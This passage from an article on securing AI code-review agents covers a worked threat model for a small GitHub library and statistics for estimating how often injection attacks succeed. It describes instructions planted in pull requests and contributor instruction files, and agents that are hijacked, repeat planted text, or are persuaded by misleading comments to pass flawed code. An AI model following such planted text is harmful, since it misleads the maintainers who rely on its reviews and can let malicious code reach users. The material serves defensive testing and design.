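The US standards agency NIST has less to offer so far on this exact problem. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, provide its standard vocabulary for attacks on AI and ways to reduce them. In January 2026, NIST (2026) asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. It also plans sets of security controls adapted to different kinds of AI. Its project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October, lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed subjects, but the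 only draft it offers is an outline for predictive AI. (The odd title follows a September executive order that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project was previously called COSAiS.)

The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Whether reviewing a stranger's code qualifies depends mostly on how the developer sets up the agent. An agent that reviews public code and can only comment seems to qualify, but one that can merge the change or holds the credentials for publishing releases does not.

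### A worked model for a small project

Suppose two volunteers maintain a small date-parsing library in a public GitHub repository. They receive about ten pull requests a month, mostly from people they don't know, and want an agent to comment on each one before they look at it. Their threat model could fit on one page.

| Entry | For this project |
|---|---|
| Assets | The main branch and published releases, the repository token, the AI provider's key, the monthly budget, and the honesty of each review |
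| Possible authors | Of the change, its description and its commit messages: anyone with a GitHub account. Of the main branch: the maintainers and everyone whose work they have merged |
| Files treated as instructions | One AGENTS.md file, from the main branch only |
| Tools, credentials and network | The agent can read and search files. It has no shell, web access or MCP servers. The job has a read-only token, and the harness holds the provider key |
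| Moment of trust | When a maintainer merges a change. Opening a pull request grants nothing |
| Assumptions | The language model may follow any instruction in the contribution. GitHub, the harness and the AI provider enforce the limits they document |
| Output | A comment for the maintainers, which doesn't count as an approval |
| Revise when | The harness, language model, tools or permissions change; GitHub changes its rules; the maintainers start merging without reading; and every six months |

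The hardest choice is which event should start the job. GitHub withholds the provider key from an ordinary job started from a fork, so the maintainers need the privileged event, `pull_request_target`, and must now explicitly allow it. Using this event is acceptable only if the job never runs the contributor's code. The workflow therefore checks out the main branch and gives the agent the proposed change as plain text. The harness starts in a folder with none of the contributor's files, so it can't load their instruction file or execute their settings.

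The tests run in a separate job under the ordinary `pull_request` event, with no agent and no secrets. Hostile code in the pull request will still run there, but on a temporary machine with a read-only token. GitHub's approval step for new contributors can let the maintainers review the code before it runs.

A third job, which doesn't use a language model, removes images and links from the review and posts it. This job has permission to comment, which the agent's job lacks. A short script also labels any pull request that changes instruction files, workflows, build scripts or tests, so that a persuasive description can't distract the maintainers from those edits. The provider key is used only for this project and has a monthly spending limit.

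Under this arrangement, the agent can't run the code, so it will miss bugs that only appear when the code runs. The maintainers also have to maintain three jobs instead of using a vendor's ready-made workflow, and a mistake in the job with the provider key could undo much of the protection. Restricting the agent to trusted authors would be simpler, but it would exclude most of this project's pull requests.

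The main remaining risk is that the agent passes code that has a flaw. It has to read the contributor's text, and a comment in the code might persuade it that the flaw is harmless or outside the scope of the review. None of the chosen defences prevents this. The maintainers can accept the risk as long as they read every change themselves and use the agent's review only to find additional problems. If they get busy and start merging whatever the agent passes, the most serious risk in the document changes from a misleading comment to malicious code in a release.

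Some smaller risks remain. A flaw in the harness might expose the provider key, though the spending limit caps the loss. Someone could submit enough pull requests to use up the budget, which would stop reviews until the next month. The document also covers only the server. A maintainer who downloads a contribution and opens it with an agent on her laptop puts her personal files and credentials at risk, and she needs a separate threat model for that.

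David C suggests logging tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failed attempts may show up in the log before one succeeds. That should work well here, since the agent has so few tools that a request for one it lacks would be unusual, and ten pull requests a month are few enough for somebody to read the log.

### What tests can show

A handful of tests can check the defences that are fixed rules. The maintainers can use an account with no special rights to open a harmless pull request containing its own AGENTS.md, then confirm that the harness ignores the file and that the job's token has no write access. Running the test from the owner's account could give a different result, as it did for one GitInject attack.

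Gore's results suggest recording more than pass or fail. He also used "mixed", for example when the agent didn't act on a planted instruction but repeated it on the screen, where another program or agent might pick it up. Repeating the instruction would be at least a partial failure for a reviewer whose comments other tools read.

The language model's behaviour varies between runs, so testing it means estimating how often an attack succeeds. The 95% Wilson upper bound used for the GitInject results is about $3.84/(n + 3.84)$ after $n$ runs without a success, and it falls slowly as $n$ grows.

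| Runs without a success | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 72 | 5.1% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.5% |

Even a 0.5% attack success rate may be too high for a workflow that anyone can trigger, since an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.995^{200}$).

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts, for example, covered only 72 scenarios. Survey statisticians handle this kind of grouping with an effective sample size,

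$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). With $m = 10$, a $\rho$ of 0.5 cuts 720 runs to about 131 and raises the upper bound to just under 3%. With a $\rho$ of 1, only the 72 scenarios count and the bound is 5.1%. A set of results with no successes can't reveal which value is right. In the GitInject tests, all five runs of a combination always agreed, which suggests that $\rho$ can be high. Trying more scenarios is therefore usually a better use of a testing budget than repeating the same ones.

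Even with more runs, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's attack on auto mode was not one of them. NIST similarly concluded from its own experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to adapt, even when a new system has dealt with the known attacks. The six agencies are more pessimistic, and say that results from current evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use.

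A single success is much easier to interpret, because it proves that the route is open in the tested configuration, whatever the average rate. Comparisons are also informative if only one thing changes, as when Isbarov and colleagues moved the same text from a pull request's description to an instruction file.

The two maintainers could use such a comparison to test their reviewer's honesty. They could prepare twenty small changes with known flaws, have the agent review each one with and without a misleading explanation, and count how many flaws it reports. They should also include some sound changes, because an agent that objects to everything would get a perfect score on the flawed ones. Even if the explanations never hide a flaw in the twenty changes, similar explanations could still hide flaws as much as 16% of the time. That result would be good enough to use the agent for a second opinion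 on code they will read anyway, but not for deciding what to merge.
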